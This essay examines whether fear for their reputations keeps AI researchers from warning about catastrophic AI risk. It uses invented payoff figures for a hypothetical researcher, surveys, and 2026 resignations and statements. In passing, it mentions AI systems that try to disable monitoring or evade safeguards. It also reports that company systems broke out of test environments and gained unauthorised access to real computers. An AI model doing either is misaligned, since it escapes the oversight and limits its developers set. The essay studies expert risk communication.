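Sharing the blame also requires competent experts to make the same mistakes. This is plausible for AI researchers, who work with similar systems, read the same papers and have all seen the same absence of disaster so far. Leading experts have badly misjudged new technologies before. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, gives the example of Wilbur Wright, who thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away and achieved it two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible,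 three years before he oversaw one. Two famous mistakes are weak evidence of how often experts err. But if even the best AI researchers are often wrong about their field's future but still well regarded, Keynes's strongest claim is more likely to hold for them than for most professions.

### The fear of looking foolish

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety. His essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, starts with a psychology experiment. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. A student who was alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 per cent of the time. Of eight groups of three real students,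 five did nothing.

Yudkowsky argues that people are more willing to leave a building because of a fire alarm than because of smoke under a door, even though the smoke is better evidence of a fire. When the alarm sounds, everyone knows that it is acceptable to leave. Without it, "the reluctance to be seen looking foolish" holds people back. He expects no such alarm for AGI. Any sign short of AGI itself will be open to dispute, so people who wait until they can express concern without embarrassment will wait until it is too late.

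Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel on which most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. He asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI would not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists offered hesitant answers. He took this as a sign that they had been saying what the audience approved of, without consulting any real forecast. But their hesitation shows only that they had no two-year forecasts ready, not that any of them privately expected AGI soon.

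The fear of looking foolish differs slightly from the fear in Scharfstein and Stein's model, which is the fear of looking unskilled. A student who runs from harmless steam looks nervous but not unskilled, because nobody expects a student to be an expert on smoke. For Diana the two fears mostly coincide, because judging AI systems is her job and a false alarm would make her look unskilled as well as nervous.

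According to Grace (2021), Latané and Darley favoured another explanation of the smoke experiment, that people who see others relaxing may sincerely conclude there is no danger. That is closer to an informational cascade, and the students' behaviour would look the same under either explanation. More direct evidence comes from *The social disincentives of warning about unlikely risks* (Caviola 2024), in which Lucius Caviola and three colleagues found across ten studies that people were reluctant to warn of unlikely but enormous risks because they could look bad if nothing happened.

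Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, accepts that shame makes people less cautious but thinks Yudkowsky exaggerates its power. She points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was ringing. She thinks societies rarely get a moment that frees everyone to act at once. Instead, evidence accumulates and a few people speak early despite the embarrassment, each making it easier for the next. Concern about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, began with a few scientists in the 1970s and led to the Asilomar conference, although other scientists objected throughout.

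Grace adds that people find it easier to express concern when they can point to something other than their own judgement. Diana could say "look at these test results" with less risk to her reputation than if she said "I think this could end in disaster". But her audience lacks the judgement that makes the results alarming, and the results don't include it.

The early speakers in this account resemble A, who alone bears the risk of committing to a view. Some topics increase that risk. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022) describes a "reputation trap", a subject so disreputable that anyone who takes it seriously becomes disreputable too. The philosopher Huw Price co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn. They meant it partly as a "reputational counterweight" that would use the university's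 good name to make neglected dangers respectable to study.

Price's main example of a reputation trap is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen near room temperature. The example is awkward because most physicists think the claim is false, and Price grants that far more fringe ideas have failed than succeeded. Scientists who think less of a colleague for taking up a fringe idea may therefore be reasoning correctly, like the employers in the model who treat dissent as a bad sign. But this reasoning can do great harm if the idea they dismiss is a true warning of a catastrophe.

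### When a warning pays

The following figures are invented. They show how Diana's reputation would change in each case if she cared about nothing else.

| | Disaster comes | No disaster comes |
|---|---|---|
| Diana warned | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| Diana said nothing | −0.05 | 0 |

Silence costs her little after a disaster because most of her colleagues were silent too. If p is the probability that she assigns to the disaster, warning is at least as good for her reputation as silence when

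0.30p − 0.10(1 − p) ≥ −0.05p,

which gives p ≥ 0.10/0.45, or about 22 per cent. This is the same kind of threshold that Lukyanov and Vlasova derived for an expert recommending a risky option, except that the safe choice now carries a small share of the blame.

An audience that follows Bayes' rule could arrive at figures like these. Suppose half of all scientists are competent. If the danger is real, 24 per cent of competent scientists and 6 per cent of the others warn of it. If it is not real, 4 per cent of competent scientists and 6 per cent of the others warn. A warning that proves right then raises a scientist's reputation from 0.50 to 0.80, and a false alarm lowers it to 0.40. Silence before a disaster lowers it only to 0.45, because 76 per cent of competent scientists were also silent. Strictly, silence should also raise reputation by about 0.005 when no disaster comes, which would raise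 the threshold from 22 to 23 per cent.

The calculation assumes that someone will be left to give Diana credit. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI system capable of killing everyone would not first make a clumsy mistake that gave people time to react. If there is half a chance that nobody survives a disaster to judge her, both the reward for warning and the blame for silence are worth half as much:

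0.15p − 0.10(1 − p) ≥ −0.025p.

The threshold rises to 0.10/0.275, or about 36 per cent. If a disaster would certainly leave nobody to judge her, no probability below 100 per cent would make warning worthwhile, because people could judge her only if the disaster had not happened and her warning had proved wrong.

Shared blame affects Diana's threshold less than the penalty for a false alarm does. If she faced no penalty for staying silent before a disaster, the threshold would be 25 per cent instead of 22, and if that penalty were 0.20, the threshold would still be 17 per cent. Halving the penalty for a false alarm to 0.05 lowers the threshold to 12.5 per cent. So, at least with these numbers, an institution that wanted to hear more warnings would do better to reduce the penalty for false alarms than to punish silence.

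### When a warning is worth giving

For society, a warning can be worth giving at far lower probabilities. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to an average American, which is more than a year's output per person. That values a life at $10 million. Suppose that a warning would lead to safety measures costing $1,000 a person, and that these would halve the risk. The measures would be worthwhile if

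p × 0.5 × $10,000,000 ≥ $1,000,

that is, if the probability of disaster were at least 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000. Diana's own threshold of 22 per cent is more than a thousand times as high.

The gap depends on what people do with the warning. If the measures cost $50,000 a person and removed only a tenth of the risk, society's threshold would be a probability of 5 per cent. But a warning does not commit people to such measures, and they might first check, at little cost, whether Diana is right. People may also ignore her, but that possibility does not change society's threshold in this example, because an ignored warning brings neither the cost nor the benefit.

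Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, also compares AI with Covid. Quality Digest reports his estimate that the United States gave up around 4 per cent of its output at the height of the pandemic to slow a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of those it infected. In most of the scenarios Jones models, it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of output every year to reduce the risk from AI, even if he gives no weight to future generations.

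AI could also bring great benefits, and a warning might delay them. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) weigh such benefits against the risk of extinction by asking what a planner acting for all of humanity would do. They find that even a low risk of extinction justifies large spending on safety. The planner might accept the risk if well-being could rise without limit as people grew richer, but even then would pay a great deal to reduce it.

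Ordinary safety standards are stricter still. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) proposes that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. For a danger to the whole species, Price suggests a very rough upper limit of about one in 10 million, the accident rate of commercial flights.

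The obvious objection is that such a rule would give a veto to anyone who can imagine a big enough disaster. Price replies that people should consider who is warning them, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But this makes the rule depend on experts' reputations, and a scientist who wants to protect their reputation may not warn anyone.

### Warnings that nobody can score

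The 22 per cent threshold assumes that Diana's warning does not affect the danger. If people heed it, they may prevent the disaster that would have proved her right. *Big Bang, Low Bar* gives the example of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who worked on the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, Boisjoly and his colleagues argued for hours that cold weather could make the rockets' seals fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, and their managers overruled them. The shuttle exploded after launch the next day, killing all seven people on board. The disaster proved Boisjoly right, but if NASA had waited for warmer weather and the launch had gone well, many people would have remembered him as the engineer who held up a shuttle for nothing.

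The effect on Diana's incentive can be large. Suppose her audience gives her no credit if no disaster happens, and someone will always be left to judge her. The table shows how likely she must think a disaster would be without her warning before she has an incentive to speak.

| Chance that the warning prevents a disaster that was coming | Probability of disaster at which warning pays |
|---|---|
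| 0% | 22% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 77% |
| 90% | No probability is high enough |

A scientist gets less credit for a warning when it would do more good. An audience could correct this by looking for signs of the danger other than the disaster itself. If engineers who followed Diana's advice found that a system had been evading its safeguards, they could credit her even though nobody came to harm.

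Forecasters can also make their predictions easier to check. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts of what will happen if people do or don't take a given step. Diana might forecast that if a company trains its next system in the usual way, the system will try to disable its monitoring in at least 1 per cent of tests. The company could check this within a year. A forecast of what will happen if nobody acts is harder to score, because somebody usually acts.

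A careful warning can look wrong even if nobody acts on it. If Diana says there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster and she is exactly right, there will be no disaster nine times out of ten. Her audience may remember only that she warned of one. An audience that scored probabilities properly would lose little confidence in her if no disaster came, and gain much more if one did. Suppose she says 10 per cent, her colleagues say 1 per cent, and observers think each side is equally likely to be right. If no disaster comes, they should lower the probability that Diana was right from 50 per cent to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.99), or 48 per cent. If one does come, they should raise it to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 91 per cent.

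By this standard, a false alarm should lower Diana's reputation by about 0.02, not the 0.10 in the earlier example. If observers took silence as agreement with her colleagues, she would benefit from speaking whenever her own estimate was above 5.5 per cent. But the smaller penalty applies only if both sides give numbers and the audience remembers them. If people hear every warning as a claim that disaster is coming, she faces the larger penalty again.

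There may never be an agreed date for the test either. Growiec and Prettner list published estimates, ranging from 2027 to 2047, of when AI could replace all human labour. If Diana's 10 per cent refers to the next twenty years and the risk is spread evenly over them, ten quiet years should lower the probability that she was right only from 50 to 49 per cent. Critics may call her warning a false alarm long before then. If she names no date, nobody can ever prove her wrong, but that also protects people who issue warnings carelessly. A colleague who says only that the danger is far off can't be proved wrong either. Yudkowsky notes that experts tend to say a technology is fifty years away whether it is fifty years away or two.

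Smaller disasters might settle the matter sooner, but people could disagree about how to interpret them. *Will there be warning shots?* gives the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the real danger is AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build better defences. A scientist who had warned of AI escaping human control would then get little credit.

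### Concern for the outcome

So far Diana has cared only about her reputation, but people who study a possible catastrophe usually also want to prevent it. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of disaster and one chance in 1,000 that her warning would prevent it. She should speak if preventing the disaster matters to her at least about 9,500 times as much as the difference between being thought certainly incompetent and certainly competent. That is a large multiple, but the disaster might kill everyone she knows. If her warning has only one chance in a million of preventing it, the multiple rises to about 9.5 million, and staying quiet is easier to justify.

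A scientist who cares about the outcome may also keep quiet now to be more useful later. If Diana expects to have much better evidence in two years, she may not want to risk her credibility on a weaker case today. She then values her reputation only as a means of influencing the outcome, but to an outsider she looks like someone protecting a career. This reasoning can also become an excuse, since she can always expect better evidence if she waits another two years.

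### Audiences with opposite conventions

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, everyone who judges the managers shares the same view of them, but AI researchers face audiences that disagree about which position is respectable. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as "fearmongering narratives". Price points out that the people it dismissed included some of the field's leading scientists. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), 2023 was also the year the Center for AI Safety published its statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 28 countries signed a declaration raising concerns about catastrophic risks.

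In a group where most people have already warned, silence is the unusual choice. A false alarm might lower Diana's reputation there by only 0.05, because others would have raised it too, while silence before a disaster might lower it by 0.20. If a correct warning still raises it by 0.30, the threshold falls to 0.05/0.55, or 9 per cent. If she cares equally about her reputation in this group and the first one, the threshold is 15 per cent.

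Reputational herding can therefore produce warnings as well as silence. A researcher at a safety organisation who has come to doubt the danger has a reason to hide their view, and so does a worried researcher in a sceptical department. In both groups, public statements would make opinion look more uniform than it is.

Each audience can also explain away the other's position. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, found six speakers who blamed complacency and denial for delaying work on safety, partly because researchers censor themselves. Another attributed talk of extinction to men's anxiety about their status. *Trust is gone AI safety needs individuals* complains that warnings from AI companies look to the public like marketing for investors. If people believe that a company profits from making its products sound powerful, a warning from one of its scientists tells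 them little about that scientist's judgement, as with the experts with known biases in *Anonymous Accountability*.

### Predictions that could fail

If concern for reputation keeps scientists quiet, those who work among sceptics should express more worry in private than in public when they answer the same question. If their answers match, reputation is not keeping them quiet. They may simply not be worried, and some may not have looked into the matter. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. As with climate scientists, a gap alone would not show what they were afraid of. Looking at groups where warning is the norm would help, because the model predicts the opposite gap there, with some scientists expressing less worry in private than in public.

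Scientists' public statements should also follow those of respected peers, even without new evidence about AI. Joint statements should attract people who would not have spoken alone, because the signatories would share the blame for a false alarm. Anonymous surveys before and after a prominent scientist's warning could show why others followed it. If they trusted that scientist's judgement, as in an informational cascade, their anonymous estimates of the danger should rise along with their public ones. If they were protecting their reputations, only their public statements should change. The prediction that scientists follow their peers fails if they speak up when new test results appear, regardless of who else has spoken.

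Finally, if the model is right, scientists will become more candid once the common view shifts. With the invented figures, someone who puts the risk at 15 per cent would stay silent while warnings were rare and speak once they were common, without having learned anything new about AI. Anonymous answers or private letters from before the shift would be better evidence of this than scientists' later claims to have been worried for years, because memory is unreliable and such claims make them look wiser than their colleagues. If the earlier records show that the scientists were not worried, then they changed their minds, and fear for their reputations does not explain their silence. If they were worried and still say nothing after most of their peers have spoken, something other than the fear of standing alone is holding them back.

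## What AI researchers say and what speaking has cost them

As with climate scientists, the best test of whether AI researchers hide their fears would be to compare the same people's public and anonymous answers. Two large surveys of the field have only anonymous answers, reported as totals, so they can't be matched to what each person says publicly. The surveys are still useful because if researchers were secretly afraid, their anonymous answers should show it.

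### Surveys of researchers' fears

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report the larger of the two surveys. In June and July 2024 their team at University College London wrote to 99,516 people who had recently posted papers on AI, and analysed 4,260 replies. Only 3 per cent of the answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" concerned existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. Malicious use came up in 11 per cent, misinformation in 9 per cent and lost jobs in 7 per cent.

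The 3 per cent figure depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. The researcher who did most of the sorting acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article for Responsible AI UK, that it involved subjective judgement. Worries about controlling AI, superintelligence, unspecified safety problems and people losing their power to act were counted separately from existential risk. Adding them gives 12 per cent at most, still a small minority.

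But a person's greatest worry is weak evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is. Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, asked about likelihood in 2023. One version of its question was about the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 researchers who answered this version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Someone who puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 5 per cent may still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening.

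With the invented figures for Diana, a warning helps a scientist's reputation only if they put the risk at 22 per cent or more where warnings are rare, or 9 per cent or more where they are common. The median researcher in 2023 put the risk below both thresholds, but far above the one in 5,000 at which a warning could be worth giving for society. A typical researcher could therefore have had good reason to warn the public but nothing to gain personally by doing so.

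Both surveys may misrepresent the profession. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed replies from about 4 per cent of the people they invited; the response rate they give, 7.6 per cent, counts everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people and heard from 2,778, or 14 per cent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought the questions promoted the idea of an existential threat. AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* that small changes in wording affect the answers, and says it therefore asks several versions.

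Surveys from 2026 suggest that researchers have become more worried. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (International Business Times, 2026) describes another, in which respondents saw a 20 per cent chance that AI would do something catastrophic within five years, such as causing a million deaths. A million deaths is a much lower bar than extinction, so this figure does not show how far opinion has moved since 2023. Asking the 2023 question again, anonymously, would show that. If the median answer has risen, researchers have changed their minds, whereas if it is still 5 per cent, the more alarming public statements of 2026 may reflect greater candour.

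### Universities and AI companies

Neither large survey reports whether researchers would be willing to warn in public or what they fear would happen to them if they did. Interviews with 25 researchers come closer. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) conducted them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and published the remarks without names. The interviews were about AI that takes over the work of AI researchers and so speeds up its own improvement, which 20 of the 25 counted among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

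Several researchers described opposite conventions in universities and the leading AI companies. A doctoral student said that academics who raised such scenarios risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that in academia "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough", which suggests that scepticism makes a person look competent. In the companies, managers encouraged the discussion. One company researcher thought that academics avoided the subject for fear they would "lose funding or something".

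The student was speaking from experience, but the remark about funding is a company employee's impression of universities. Neither speaker named anyone who had lost a grant or a post. Even when speaking anonymously, the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about runaway progress, which suggests that many of them sincerely doubted it.

People in each setting may also agree because like-minded people chose to work there. Some company researchers told Field and colleagues that strong believers tend to leave universities for the leading companies. If so, the companies could become more worried and the universities more sceptical without anyone hiding an opinion. The sample was also not typical, since only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to talk, and many of those had already published on the subject or knew someone involved in the study.

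### How researchers explain their timing

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton told the *New York Times* he had previously thought AI with general abilities was decades away. On this account, he said little at first because he was not very worried, and when he became worried, he resigned because he did not want to speak as a Google employee. Neither reason involves a fear of looking incompetent. But this is Hinton's own recollection, and most people would find it easier to admit to a change of mind than to a fear of ridicule.

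The best-known resignation of 2026 was by Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he left because of the pressure to win the race while AI systems were becoming harder to monitor. He also wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

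Some of his colleagues quickly confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10 per cent. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

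This looks like the pattern the model predicts, in which one person speaks and makes it safer for others to follow. But some of those who agreed had voiced their worries publicly for years. Paul Christiano, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon, wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016 (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Hubinger and Benton work on safety, so their views may not be typical of the people building AI. Showing that Coxon made his colleagues more candid would require knowing what they had said, and privately believed, before he resigned.

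That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic also announced, about a week apart, that their systems had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computers (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Researchers who spoke up afterwards may have been reacting to this new evidence, to one another, or to both.

The same difficulty applies to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" of a possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. A worried researcher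 whose colleagues stay silent can't tell whether they share the worry.

Only 76 personal comments accompany the statement, so at least 93 per cent of the signatories added nothing but their names. They might not have spoken alone, but writing a comment also takes longer than signing. Signing carried little risk. Amodei and several companies' chief scientists signed too, and Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". The statement warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond human control but gives neither a probability nor a date, so nobody can prove it a false alarm.

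A signature is also an imprecise guide to what someone believes. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of the first people to sign a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, notes that even the experts the organisers approached personally did not agree with every line. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent is much better evidence of his beliefs than any of the 1,171 signatures is of the signer's.

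### Costs and rewards

Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic by resigning after four months, because employees receive them only after six. That makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing for Anthropic, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he also said he was leaving the industry altogether. Both losses came from resigning rather than from warning, and Hubinger gave his own alarming estimate while still leading a team at Anthropic.

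Others who warned have done well since. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", was working at Anthropic when he signed the July statement. Hinton won a Nobel Prize the year after he left Google. The prize was for his earlier research, not his warning, but the warning evidently did not ruin his standing as a scientist. Coxon gained influence, at least briefly. His posts reached more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

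Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since a public backlash against data centres had made people more willing to listen. A post may also spread because many people are already sharing it, whether or not it is true. View counts are therefore a poor measure of how credible people found the writer.

The press has been less kind. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, he warned that "the world is in peril". Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, doubted that the resignation had much to do with the AI industry and noted that Sharma planned to explore a poetry degree. Fortune (2026) responded to Coxon's resignation with "Another day, another doomsday AI post". Newport treated the agreement of Coxon's colleagues as a threat in the headline of an essay, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Lennard (2026), in *Tech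 CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that such talk distracts from harm that AI is already doing.

These critics question the speakers' seriousness, conduct or priorities. They do not say that Coxon or Hubinger is bad at research, which is the judgement experts fear in Scharfstein and Stein's model. Journalists also do not hire researchers or award grants, and the opinions of the people who do are much harder to observe.

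A handful of famous cases also cannot show how risky it is to warn. Reporters are unlikely to hear of a junior researcher who raised concerns and then failed to get a job. Hinton was eminent enough to risk speaking, and others may have kept quiet because their positions were weaker. A better study would follow a large group of AI researchers for several years, as Chevalier and Ellison did with fund managers. It would compare the jobs and grants of those who warned with those of equally accomplished colleagues who did not.

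### Which view is now conventional

Five years ago, people could still easily present concern about AI as a fringe position. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a collection of arguments against worrying, quotes two academics who considered the chance of runaway AI "exceedingly small" and believed most leading researchers agreed. By July 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI had signed a statement about losing control of AI.

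In the leading companies, a researcher who calls AI dangerous now agrees with management. Coxon departed from the common view only by saying that the companies were acting irresponsibly and by leaving. Amodei agreed with much of what Coxon said and, as paddo observes, published a plan to keep building. The convention in these companies is to warn of the danger and keep building. It protects reputations well, because those who follow it can point to their warnings if a disaster comes and to what they built if none does.

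Outside the companies, views differ. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The federal government has taken the opposite position. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that President Donald Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", and that month he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". By November he had expressed some openness to more guardrails. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that critics in China have called the American companies' talk of slowing down a "Cold War tactic".

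So the same statement about AI's dangers can be conventional at Anthropic, popular with voters and unwelcome in the White House. A company researcher who privately thinks the danger is exaggerated may now have more reason to keep quiet than one who is worried, while the opposite may be true for a university scientist who depends on federal grants. The 2025 interviews suggest that many academics were still sceptical, but they predate the incidents and resignations of 2026.

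Warnings now also carry a legal risk. In November 2026 a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced AI (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The complaint relies partly on the companies' own acknowledgements that their technology might one day destroy humanity, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Company lawyers may well respond by advising executives to say less. If executives do become more guarded, that will be evidence of concern about liability and won't show whether they fear looking incompetent.

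### Other reasons for silence

Most AI researchers have issued no public warning, and reputational caution is only one possible reason. The table shows how to distinguish it from five others.

| Reason for silence | Anonymous answers | What would lead the person to speak |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of looking incompetent | More worried than in public | Respected peers speaking first |
| Sincere disagreement | The same as in public | New evidence about AI |
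| The employer's interests | More worried than in public | Leaving the company, or having no more shares to lose |
| A confidentiality agreement | More worried about the employer's own systems, but the same about AI in general | The end of the agreement |
| Lack of time | The same as in public, if anyone asks | A short statement to sign or a journalist's call |
| Protecting the field's funding | More worried, unless the survey itself might make news | Funding that no longer depends on public enthusiasm |

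Sincere disagreement has the most evidence. Few researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry in 2024, even in a survey that did not identify them. Some may never have considered the matter closely. One doctoral student told Field and colleagues that most AI researchers do not even think about AI improving itself. However, 78 per cent of the experts surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though a researcher who holds that opinion can still leave the warning to someone else.

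Hinton's resignation shows that an employer's interests can matter even to someone with an established reputation. Shares may have a similar effect on people with less money. Anthropic's six-month rule offers a way to check. Employees' opinions of AI should not change suddenly on the day they receive their shares, so if they become noticeably more outspoken that week, money was probably holding some of them back. A confidentiality agreement is a weaker explanation for complete silence, since it might bar a researcher from describing an unreleased system but not normally from giving a general opinion about AI's future.

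The wish to protect the whole field is the hardest motive to tell apart from concern for one's own reputation. *AI Risk Skepticism* records the argument that public talk of danger could bring regulation and another AI "winter", a period when funding dries up. Scientists who accept this argument may keep quiet even if they have no fear of looking foolish. Some climate scientists had a similar concern that false alarms would discredit their profession.

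An experiment could separate reputational caution from most other motives. Researchers would all estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, a random half of them anonymously and the rest knowing that their answers would appear under their names. Before answering, half of each group would be told, truthfully, that several respected colleagues had given high estimates. Suppose this news raised the average anonymous estimate from 10 to 12 per cent and the average named estimate from 4 to 11 per cent. The 2-point rise among the anonymous researchers would show how much people had learned from their colleagues' opinions. The named estimates would have risen by 7 points, and the most likely reason for the extra 5 would be that those researchers no longer expected to be alone in giving a high estimate.
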